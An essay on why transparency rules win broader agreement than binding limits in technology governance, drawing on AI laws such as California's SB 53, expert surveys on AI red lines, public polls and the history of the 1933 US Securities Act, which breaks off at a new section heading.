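# Why transparency rules win agreement in technology governance when binding limits do not

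## What is the difference between a transparency rule and a binding limit?

A government that wants to reduce the harm an industry does can set a binding limit, which orders companies to change their conduct, or a transparency rule, which orders them to disclose it. In the United States, companies that sell securities to the public have had to publish their finances since the 1930s, and a 1986 law requires many factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. More recently, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most powerful AI systems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

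Disclosure laws often win support from people who cannot agree on what to forbid. This may be because disclosure works, or because it requires little of its supporters and its targets. A more practical reason, which Weil, Graham and Fung give in *Targeting Transparency*, is that governments turn to disclosure when "rules, taxes, or subsidies prove impractical".

A transparency rule is a legal duty to publish or report information, and it leaves the underlying conduct lawful. A binding limit restricts the conduct itself, through a ban, a cap, a required safeguard, or a licence that a company needs before it acts. The practical difference is who decides what is good enough. Under federal workplace safety standards, a manager can look up whether a machine needs a guard and know whether the plant complies. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies,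 points out that a company under a disclosure rule gets no such clear signal. It has to work out where it stands from how customers, investors or neighbours respond to the information, and "both users and disclosers are free to take no action at all."

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation.

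In a safety framework, a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping someone with only basic training make a biological weapon.

### The steps from publication to prohibition

Most real rules fall somewhere between a plain duty to publish and an outright ban. Suppose one company runs a factory that cleans metal parts with a solvent, 40 tonnes of which evaporate through the roof vents each year. Another is about to launch a frontier AI model and has found in its own tests that the model gives a beginner some real help towards making a dangerous pathogen. Eight kinds of rule, ordered roughly from mild to strict, would apply to these invented companies as follows.

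| Rule | The factory must | The AI developer must | Still lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | post its yearly release, 40 tonnes, on a public register | post its safety framework and a summary of the pathogen test | releasing 40 tonnes, or 80; launching the model as it is |
| Reporting to government | notify the environment agency when a solvent tank bursts | send the state an incident report: a notice that a serious safety failure has happened or nearly happened | the same conduct, and the public may never see the notice |
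| Enforceable published promises | meet the target it has announced, say 30 tonnes | follow its own framework, for instance a rule against launching without a filter on biology questions | promising little; changing the promise openly |
| Third-party audit | let outside engineers measure the vents and check its figures | let an outside body check its test records against its framework | carrying on after a bad audit, unless another rule forbids it |
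| Liability | pay neighbours whose illness a court traces to the solvent | pay the victims of an attack that a court traces to the model | releasing and launching, for a company prepared to pay |
| Required safeguards | fit a vapour filter, or stay under 10 tonnes | install the biology filter and show that it resists evasion | releasing what remains; selling the filtered model |
| Licensing | get a permit before it runs the cleaning line | get approval before it trains or launches the model | only what the permit or approval covers |
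| Prohibition | stop using the solvent | neither build nor sell a model with this capability | cleaning with something else; selling weaker models |

Transparency rules can require companies to publish information or to report it to the government, which may not share it with the public. Early American factory laws made employers record injury rates for the government, but workers did not see the figures. Fung and colleagues date true public disclosure in workplace safety to 1983, when a federal rule gave workers information about the dangerous chemicals they handled. SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. Companies must publish their safety frameworks on their websites and report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The statute exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law.

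A law is harder to classify as a transparency rule or a binding limit when it makes companies keep the promises they publish. When an earlier version of SB 53 came before the California Assembly, the official analysis observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans, which is typical of a pure disclosure rule. But the enacted text in AGORA obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promises not to launch without a biology filter and the developer then launches without one, it breaks the law, so it has in effect written its own binding limit. It may change that limit if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. How much the promise restrains the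 developer depends on how precise it is, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to write vaguely.

A third-party audit is a check by an outside body of whether a company's claims and practices match its obligations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires one every year from frontier developers. The audit makes the company's statements more likely to be true but doesn't change the standard of conduct. Audits are still worth having. In the toxic release system, Fung and colleagues found no systematic auditing, and companies sometimes reported sudden falls in pollution after changing only their method of estimating it.

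Liability allows the conduct but makes the company pay for any damage afterwards. It works best where a court can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. Illness caused by solvents may take decades to appear, by which time the factory may have closed, and a catastrophe involving an AI model could cost more than any developer can pay.

When the state requires safeguards, it starts to specify conduct. It can name the equipment, as Congress did in 1970 when it made manufacturers and utilities fit certain "scrubbers" to their smokestacks, or it can set a result and let the company choose the means. A required result needs a reliable measure. An inspector can measure the solvent vapour from one of the two invented companies, but methods for measuring how much the other's model helps a would-be poisoner are much less settled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer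 and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

The order from mild to strict is only rough. A permit that an agency grants to every applicant means some paperwork for the factory, while a large enough court award closes the cleaning line just as a ban would. How strict a licence is also depends on what the agency may consider. If the agency checks only that the application is complete and honest, the licence comes close to a disclosure rule. If it may refuse a product that it judges unfair or unsafe, even when the applicant has disclosed everything, securities lawyers call this merit review.

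A single law can contain both transparency rules and binding limits. According to the summary in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules for AI, the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. It also requires risk assessments, human oversight and formal conformity checks for high-risk systems, and sets transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes.

### How disclosure is meant to change conduct

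If the factory may lawfully go on releasing 40 tonnes, something other than the law has to make it cut the release. Fung and colleagues call this mechanism the action cycle. The factory publishes its figure, and people with a stake in the matter, called users, read and understand it. The users then change what they do. For example, a family might buy a house elsewhere, a customer might find another supplier, or residents might organise a protest. The managers notice, connect the change to the solvent, and conclude that cutting the release will cost less than enduring the reaction.

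This has happened in Los Angeles County, where since 1998 restaurants have had to post in their windows the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Early research reviewed by Fung and colleagues found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. Conditions there favour the rule unusually strongly, because diners see a single letter at the door when they are choosing where to eat, and they can usually go somewhere else.

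The chain holds only if all four links do (publication, understanding, changed choices, and the company's response). As an illustration, if each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one link never holds, the chain never holds, however strong the other three are.

A transparency rule can fail because it covers the wrong companies or the wrong facts. Early toxic release reporting exempted power plants and mines, which released large amounts of toxic chemicals. SB 53 requires no report at launch for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below this threshold.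 A rule can also fail because the published information is false. Shen, Liu and colleagues found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that when rules require developers to describe their training data, outsiders have great difficulty checking the descriptions. For example, nobody can tell by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data in training it.

Someone then has to understand the information. Toxic release reports give the weight of each chemical but not how toxic it is or how much people nearby are exposed to, so a resident who reads "40 tonnes" still does not know whether to worry. A safety framework is even harder to understand because it has no common unit.

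People can use what they learn from a disclosure only if they have a choice. Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous workplace chemicals had little effect, partly because many workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to change chemicals. The link between understanding and action looks especially weak for the AI developer. Its customers choose mainly on price and performance, and most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have bought anything from the company. Pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as investors, journalists, the developer's own staff, or legislators who read the reports and write a stricter law. Such political pressure is also part of the action cycle, and community groups supplied much of it in the case of toxic releases.

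Even then, the company may not respond, or may respond badly. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on AI transparency, Graham warns that companies may lack the capacity or the interest to lower risks even when customers switch. The factory might replace its solvent with an equally harmful one that is not on the official list. *Full Disclosure* gives the example of shoppers who read new nutrition labels and choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. Fung and colleagues count such a policy as a failure because it has changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

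A transparency rule can also change a company's behaviour without any action by the users of the data. Toxic release reporting made companies add up their releases, often for the first time, and managers sometimes acted on what they learned. Managers who discover that their factory is losing 40 tonnes a year of solvent it paid for have a motive to fix the vents before any neighbour reads the register. So if users don't read the data or act on it, the rule fails as a means of public pressure, but the measuring may still do some good.

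### Four meanings of consensus

When people say a rule has consensus, they may mean that experts agree on it, that legislators vote for it, that the regulated companies accept it, or that the public favours it. Each claim needs different evidence: surveys of specialists, roll-call votes, company statements and lobbying records, or opinion polls. A rule can have one kind of support without the others. Toxicologists might agree that the factory's solvent is dangerous while the legislature declines to restrict it in order to protect the factory's jobs. A poll might find that a large majority of voters favour banning the solvent, even if they will never choose a candidate on that issue.

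California's SB 53 passed the legislature, and according to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final version while OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though both stressed the importance of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. There was no similar agreement about the danger. A few months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagreed on the probability of severe harm from AI. They also cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% felt worried about generative AI, 27% optimistic, 17% pessimistic and 11% excited. Those answers don't show what the same people thought of a disclosure law. Legislative support was not enough for a stricter bill a year earlier, which the governor vetoed.

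Industry acceptance is the hardest of the four to interpret. Fung and colleagues observe that once companies expect some disclosure to be required, they try to narrow what they must disclose, as "a second line of defense". American companies, for example, had long reported executive pay but still fought over whether the reports should include stock options. A company can therefore support a transparency bill in public after working to shrink its scope. It may also support one because compliance will change little. Brookings notes that SB 53's requirements largely matched what Anthropic was already doing, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule that required it to change its behavior.

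## Do experts agree on transparency and divide over limits?

Specialists have less at stake in a disclosure law than the companies it covers, although many work for those companies. The most direct evidence that they agree on transparency but disagree about limits is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Its abstract reports that 25 researchers disagreed about red lines, "though almost all favored transparency-based mitigations." A red line is a threshold, set in advance, that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when it is crossed.

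Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from a large technology company, a start-up and nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations.

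The interviews focused on what happens once AI can do the work of AI researchers, and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one, faster, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI, so the doubts about red lines probably did not come only from people who saw little danger.

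### Three objections to red lines

Even the interviewees who supported red lines saw problems with them. A red line has to be precise enough to apply and still match the danger that people fear, and a forecasting researcher doubted that it could do both: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, a treaty that forbids AI to improve itself would be close to the worry, but programmers already use AI to write code for new AI, so nobody could say exactly when a system had broken the rule. An inspector could check a ban on models that score above 80% on a test of research skill, but a harmless model might score above that threshold and a dangerous one below it.

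Enforcement was the next difficulty. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance.

The third objection was about timing. A former employee of a frontier company argued that red lines set too early could hold back useful work and that those set too late would be useless when people needed them. A current employee thought any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI may reach it without much happening. Another former employee saw some merit in the crudeness of red lines, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

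Disclosure rules have the same problems. A law that makes companies report their progress in automating research needs a definition of that progress, and somebody has to check the reports. California's SB 53 also has a fixed trigger, a computing threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below. A badly written reporting rule harms a company less than a badly written ban, which may be why the interviewees raised these objections only against red lines.

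### "Almost all", or five

The body of the paper doesn't support the abstract's "almost all". Field and colleagues count five participants there who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. None of the 14 core questions was about transparency. The interviewers asked how to mitigate the risks, whether there were red lines that nobody should cross, and, in an optional question, what participants thought of a treaty against AI that copies or improves itself.

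So five is a minimum. Others might have agreed if asked, and a person can favour mandatory reporting without preferring it to a red line. But the paper gives no count of those who merely favoured transparency, so no number supports "almost all". Another figure in the abstract is also hard to match with the body. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. In the body, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and six more gave mixed answers.

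An AI model sorted the transcripts to produce the charts of opinion, and only one author coded the themes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. The split over red lines appears only in a chart. The authors decline to make "definitive claims about any consensus among AI researchers".

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. One nonprofit researcher wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" instead of hard red lines, so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. The same researcher worried about companies using their best systems only internally, "because there's just less information." The most common proposals were mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more visibility into models that companies use internally, and meaningful human oversight. The last goes beyond transparency and is a binding limit,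 because a rule that keeps humans in charge of AI research restricts how a company may do it.

### What the thresholds survey found

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had a larger sample. The researchers invited 379 experts, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. In September and October 2024, 166 of them took part. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the participants. They rated 98 statements about who should set thresholds, how to justify them, how many there should be, and what a company should do after exceeding one. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

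The detailed results don't fit well with the idea that experts agree on transparency and divide over limits, though the executive summary seems to suggest it. According to the summary, most participants wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but beyond that "experts did not agree on what measures AI companies should take." In the detailed results, the statement that companies should make any breach public scored 0.81, lower than the 1.27 for the statement that a company should pause development and deployment after crossing a red line.

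The comparison is slightly biased against disclosure. The statement about going public applied to every type of threshold, including thresholds for training compute, which many experts consider a poor measure of danger. The statement about pausing applied only to red lines, which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and anyone who accepts that definition is already close to accepting a pause. Comparing responses to the same kind of threshold is fairer, as in this table of average scores from Schuett and colleagues.

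| Threshold exceeded | Notify the government | Notify an independent public body | Pause development and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Capability threshold | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.83, if the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place |
| Training compute threshold | 0.65 | 0.79 | not asked |

For red lines, support for reporting and for stopping is almost the same. For capability thresholds, which pair a worrying capability with the safeguards it requires, reporting has more support than pausing. But requiring companies to add safeguards scored 1.23, higher than either kind of notification. The type of threshold seems to matter at least as much as whether the response is disclosure or restraint.

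The participants also wanted governments to be able to enforce these thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be enforceable scored 1.46, one of the five highest averages in the survey. Its full wording was that government authorities should be able to enforce the actions companies ought to take, though some respondents may have understood it differently.

The disagreement was mostly about design. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and almost as much on whether capability thresholds should decide when a company pauses development. The participants agreed (1.13) that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities. The average response was exactly zero on whether the unreliability of risk estimates was a reason to avoid strict rules, such as a ban on deployment above a certain estimated risk.

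Experts also disagreed about reporting. Private-sector participants agreed less strongly than everyone else that companies should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold, with an average score of 0.50 against 1.33. Although this measure forbids nothing, it produced one of the widest gaps between the sectors.

The survey doesn't show whether experts want thresholds at all, because it didn't include that question. Schuett and colleagues concede that 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable, and some participants questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. The sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed might have had little opportunity to express their view in such a questionnaire.

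### Earlier surveys found support for limits

A survey found very broad expert support for limits before the European Union adopted its AI Act. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed 92 experts in spring 2023. They asked what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should place safety restrictions on the use of powerful models, and 92% agreed that they should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Fewer wanted companies to publish the results of their internal risk assessments (86.5%) or notify the state before deployment (72.5%).

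At face value, the 2023 survey shows that experts liked limits slightly better than disclosure. But Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement. That wording appears in *New Survey*, a summary for a wider audience by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. The restrictions had to be "appropriate" and the capabilities "sufficiently dangerous", and it is hard to oppose an appropriate restriction. The statement about publishing risk assessments was also easy to accept because it exempted anything that would unduly reveal proprietary information or create significant risk.

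The statements were also about what companies should do, and a person can think a company ought to pause without wanting a law that makes it pause. The 25 respondents who worked at the companies averaged 1.65 on publishing risk assessments and 0.55 on notifying the state before a launch. Other respondents averaged 1.17 and 1.23, respectively. The groups were small and their differences on single statements were not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that staff at AI companies may be comfortable with openness in general and less comfortable with a particular duty to the government.

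The following year, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on 27 measures, telling them to assume that each was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Of the 303 people invited, 76 responded. They judged whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

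Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that incident reports and sharing security information would help. Between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits of a model before its release would help, and nearly two-thirds put these audits among their ten preferred measures. Between 51% and 78% agreed on the value of red lines set by an outside body that would force an immediate halt if crossed.

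Reporting did better than red lines here, which fits the pattern. Still, a majority thought red lines would work against each of the four risks, even though the question combined a legal duty, a fixed trigger and a forced halt, all of which the 2025 interviewees disliked. The question also assumed a competent regulator, which removed the interviewees' objection about enforcement. The experts were judging effectiveness, so some may have thought a halt would work and still opposed it as too costly. Only 8% of them worked in industry, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that the many academics and nonprofit staff may have made the answers more cautious.

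### Do experts reject limits, or only fixed legal triggers?

Together, these studies give little support to the idea that experts reject limits as such, and they do not show that experts accept limits only when companies adopt them voluntarily. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists, who answered one or both of two rounds of questions in mid-2024. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice.

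When Ojanen and colleagues asked the panel to rank priorities, it put ensuring the "transparency, fairness, and trustworthiness" of AI systems first. Because these were combined in a single item, panelists could have chosen it for fairness, which may well require binding limits. The evaluation of advanced models for safety came next, followed by the regulation of computing power and by antitrust policy.

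The panel was divided on a stronger measure. When asked about a future in which safety concerns severely restrict the development and deployment of ever larger models, 48% found it desirable, 29% were neutral and 24% found it undesirable. Only 9% thought it likely. An expert who prefers a limit but expects it to fail politically may work on disclosure instead, and an observer could easily mistake that choice for a belief that disclosure is better.

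Experts most clearly resist fixing a number or a capability today that will automatically stop work on a technology they can't predict. The interviewees called for governance that adapts, and participants in the thresholds survey wanted regular updates (1.47) as well as enforcement. A regulator with discretion could provide both adaptation and enforcement. It might review each new model and decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which would be much closer to merit review than to disclosure. None of these studies offered experts a direct choice between a disclosure law, a law with fixed triggers and a regulator with discretion.

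Agreement also tends to fall as limits and disclosure rules become more specific. In 2023 nearly all respondents supported "appropriate" restrictions, but only 57% agreed that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. For disclosure, 96% wanted companies to report accidents and near misses to the state and to other companies, but only 42% wanted them to notify other companies before deploying a powerful model. Some of the apparent consensus on transparency may therefore exist because people have had to agree on few details.

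### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, shortly after the last of the Field interviews, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

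More than 100,000 people eventually signed. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. So measures other than disclosure can also attract people who otherwise agree on little. In 2026, legislators introduced bills for a ban.

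The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had earlier written a proposal for transparency rules with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Ball objected that the statement was too vague for anyone to turn into policy, which is close to the interviewees' worry about specification. The statement sets out when the ban should end, but not how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project during training or who would stop it. People could sign it without answering those questions, just as the 2023 respondents could endorse appropriate restrictions without specifying them.

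The open letter shows that people who want transparency and people who want prohibition need not be opposing groups. It can't show how opinion divides, because only people who agree with it sign it. Bengio is named as a participant in the thresholds survey and Russell in the 2023 survey, but their individual answers are anonymous.

### What people mean by transparency

If agreement on limits depends on vague wording, agreement on transparency may too. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 about generative AI, which produces text or images. The sample consisted of 250 ordinary users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers.

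Users, policymakers and builders all cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI, and all rated each of 13 transparency features as important. But they emphasized different features. Users gave higher ratings than the others to citations and sources, which let them check an answer. Policymakers put more weight on independent audits, AI's effects on society and information about training data. Builders cared more than users about statements of what a system should not be used for.

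Users were also less likely to think that current practice reflected their needs very well: 28% did, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. This may be partly because companies publish documents that most users never see. System cards, for instance, describe a system's design, testing and known risks, but only 29% of users knew of them or had used them, compared with 73% of builders. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available.

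Smith and colleagues conclude that the groups share a basic idea of what transparency is for. But a chatbot user who wants to see sources and a policymaker who wants an audit would write different laws. The 13 features did not include safety frameworks or incident reports, which are the main contents of California's SB 53. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed wanted yet another kind of transparency, about what companies do with unreleased models. A law could satisfy any one of these groups and give the others almost nothing.

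Each group's top two goals for transparency included protecting privacy. But a company can disclose exactly how it uses people's private messages and keep using them. Some people who ask for transparency may therefore want privacy protection that only a binding limit can give them.

### Does the public prefer milder measures?

Public health research suggests that ordinary people also find mild measures easier to accept. In *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues (2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes towards measures on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Support was higher for less intrusive measures and for those already in force. People were also more willing to accept restrictions on things they didn't do themselves, as when non-smokers supported rules on smoking.

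That last finding makes it risky to apply the general pattern to AI. Drinkers who answer a survey about an alcohol tax would pay the tax themselves, but a limit on training frontier models would restrict a handful of companies. Most respondents would be judging a restriction on someone else, and they may not notice its effects until a product they use becomes more expensive or arrives later.

American polls find large majorities for limits of some kind. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the superintelligence statement, in which 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute was campaigning for that position, so its choice of question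 is a reason for some caution, though Gallup also found a large majority for rules.

On this evidence, the American public seems more willing to accept limits than the interviewed researchers were to accept red lines. But "rules for AI safety" could mean an annual report or a licence, and "proven safe" does not specify who must be satisfied or by what test. The researchers had to think about where the line would go and who would check it, and their support began to divide over those questions. Neither poll result shows how many people would still favour a limit once they knew what it forbade and what they would have to give up.

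## Why did the United States choose disclosure for securities, and did it work?

In 1933, Congress wrote the first general federal law on the sale of securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). Unlike the experts in these surveys, it had to choose directly between requiring disclosure and giving a regulator the power to refuse a sale. Many states already gave regulators that power, and the first federal draft copied them.

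### Merit review in the states

In 1911 Kansas began requiring companies to get permission from its bank commissioner before selling securities in the state. The commissioner, Joseph Dolley, could refuse if he thought a company's plan was unfair or its shares did not promise a fair return. He claimed to have approved fewer than 100 of about 1,500 applicants. Other states followed, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had a "blue sky" law, named for promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. Many of these laws included merit review, which let regulators reject an offering even if the company had made full disclosure. Others, such as New York's, mainly punished fraud.

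Merit review protects buyers who never read the documents, but it replaces their judgement with an official's. In 1980 Massachusetts kept its residents out of Apple's first public share sale because it judged the price too high for the company's earnings. A rule like that may still save people from many overpriced young companies.

State officials had trouble catching sellers because they could operate in one state and sell by mail into another. In *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations*, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) working paper, Hilke (1984) examined the report that the Commerce Department wrote for the 1933 hearings. That report contained many complaints about enforcing state laws, but none that investors could not get the relevant financial information. Congress could have answered the complaints about enforcement by backing up the states' refusals. Edward Denison, a congressman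 from Illinois, had proposed this in 1922 with a bill to ban using the mail to sell securities that broke state law.

### How the first federal draft lost

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, after a stock market crash and three years of depression. A House committee estimated that Americans had bought about $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War, and that half had proved worthless. Huston Thompson, a former FTC commissioner, wrote Roosevelt's first securities bill and modelled it on the blue sky laws, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*.

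Thompson's bill required companies to register each issue of securities and let the FTC revoke the registration. Some grounds for revocation concerned honesty. For example, NAB Reports, a trade bulletin for broadcasters, described a bill, apparently this one, that let the commission act as soon as an advertisement disagreed with the registered facts. But officials could also revoke a registration because they thought the business unsound, which is merit review. According to Platt (2024), in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*, the Senate approved a proposal that let the government choose which companies could sell securities.

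Representative Sam Rayburn of Texas asked Roosevelt's adviser Raymond Moley for an alternative. Moley went to Felix Frankfurter, a law professor at Harvard, who recruited the lawyers James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran. Their draft kept registration but removed the officials' power to judge the business. Congress chose this version, which became the *Securities Act of 1933*. Its stated purpose is "to provide full and fair disclosure of the character of securities".

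Roosevelt had argued for disclosure in his message to Congress that March, writing that the government should do nothing that "might be construed as approving or guaranteeing" the soundness of new securities. If officials could refuse bad issues, buyers might assume that the rest were good and blame the government for their losses. He wanted to put "the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller". These reasons fit the later draft better than the bill he supported at the time.

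The House had a more practical reason for choosing disclosure. Representative Wolverton argued that to judge the worth of securities the government would need "a vast and extensive bureau of investigation" to value property and estimate the usefulness of patents. The House report expected only a "preliminary check-up" of each filing for obvious faults. Even checking the accounts seemed like too much work. When a senator suggested hiring five or six hundred auditors, he was told that the government would need more buildings in Washington to house them, and he replied that in that case Congress had better not pass the bill at all.

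The new law was milder than Thompson's bill, but the industry still fought it. Companies could not sell new securities until their registration took effect, and buyers could sue directors and underwriters (the banks that sell new securities to the public) over false statements. Platt describes a well-funded campaign, begun within months of the law's passage, to dismantle it.

A second law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, made companies listed on stock exchanges report regularly and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to administer both laws. Time (1934) described "four months of bitter legislative wrangling" before it passed. But that fight is weak evidence of how hard disclosure was to accept, because the bill also contained binding limits. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Securities Exchange Bill of 1934* (1934) gives its purposes as regulating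 the exchanges and preventing "inequitable and unfair practices" on them. The bill also restricted how much investors could borrow to buy shares, which directly threatened brokers' income.

### Principle, profit or improvisation?

Many histories present the 1933 Act as a choice of principle, inspired by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who distrusted both big government and big business. In 1914 he had called sunlight "the best of disinfectants". Under a disclosure law, the government would make companies tell the truth and leave investors to decide what to buy. Brandeis plausibly influenced the draft, since Frankfurter was his disciple.

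It is less clear that Brandeis's ideas persuaded Congress, since most members were not his followers. In his 1934 defence of the law, *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, Landis traced much of it to the states' experience and to earlier bills. The House also debated what officials could manage, which would have mattered even to members with no theory of markets.

A less flattering explanation is that the law protected established underwriters from competitors, as Mahoney (2001) argued in *The Political Economy of the Securities Act of 1933*. In the 1920s, newer firms with large sales forces were winning business by lining up buyers early. The Act's waiting period and its limits on early selling made that harder. Mahoney found that leading underwriters' profits and market share grew after the law passed. Those gains don't show that the underwriters got the law passed for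 that reason, and much of the industry was trying to get rid of it.

Platt's archival research suggests that both explanations give too much weight to the statute. Under the Act, a registration took effect automatically after 20 days unless the agency began formal proceedings. When registration opened in July 1933, companies filed dozens of statements (estimates run from 24 to more than 100), and Baldwin Bane, the FTC official in charge, had about a dozen employees to read them. They found every statement deficient and recommended proceedings against all the companies.

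Bane instead sent each company a letter that listed the faults and invited it to correct them. Because 20 days was too short for this, he told companies to file a trivial amendment, which restarted the clock. Once they had made the real corrections, the agency would shorten the wait. Congress had considered giving the agency the power to do that and had left it out of the Act. The differences that Platt found between the law and its administration were large:

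| | As Congress wrote the Act | As officials applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | a quick check for obvious faults | a close reading of every statement |
| Faults that matter | only material ones, important enough to affect an investor's decision | minor errors too |
| Means of correction | a formal order after notice and a chance of a hearing | a private letter, which the public could not see until 2004 |
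| Waiting time | 20 days | a median of 29 days in 1946, and 40 to 60 days by 1960 |
| Staff | no large bureaucracy | 60 by the end of 1933, 175 in 1952 |

Officials stopped more issues with letters than with their formal powers. By 1936 companies had withdrawn about $300 million of securities, more than three times the amount officials had formally blocked. But most companies corrected their documents and went ahead. Of 32,312 statements filed between 1955 and 1971, the SEC stopped 66 by order and companies withdrew 546 after a letter, about 2% in total.

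At times this procedure came close to merit review. In the 1940s and 1950s the SEC refused to shorten the wait for offerings with terms it disliked, such as a promise to cover directors' legal liability, even if the company had disclosed them. State regulators also mixed merit and disclosure review. For *State Disclosure Regulation and the Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities*, Sargent (1987) interviewed state officials and securities lawyers and found that the two methods depended on each other. Officials made most of the rules case by case, in comments on filings and in negotiations with companies' lawyers. In 1996 Congress overrode state merit review for securities on the main national exchanges, so for those securities federal disclosure rules displaced the states' binding limit.

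Bane's letters offer another explanation for Mahoney's result. Because the letters were private, only firms that filed often could learn what officials wanted. Adolf Berle, a former adviser to Roosevelt, complained in 1937 that the great Wall Street law firms were collecting "twice their usual tribute" for this knowledge. Frequent underwriters had the same advantage. Some of their gain may have come from this procedure, which Congress never voted for, and that part of the gain cannot explain why Congress voted as it did.

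Much of the statute's wording probably reflects Brandeis's influence. It probably appealed to the House largely because judging every business would have been impractical. Within months, though, the agency was reading every filing closely, which was much of the work Congress had hoped to avoid.

### Would companies disclose without a law?

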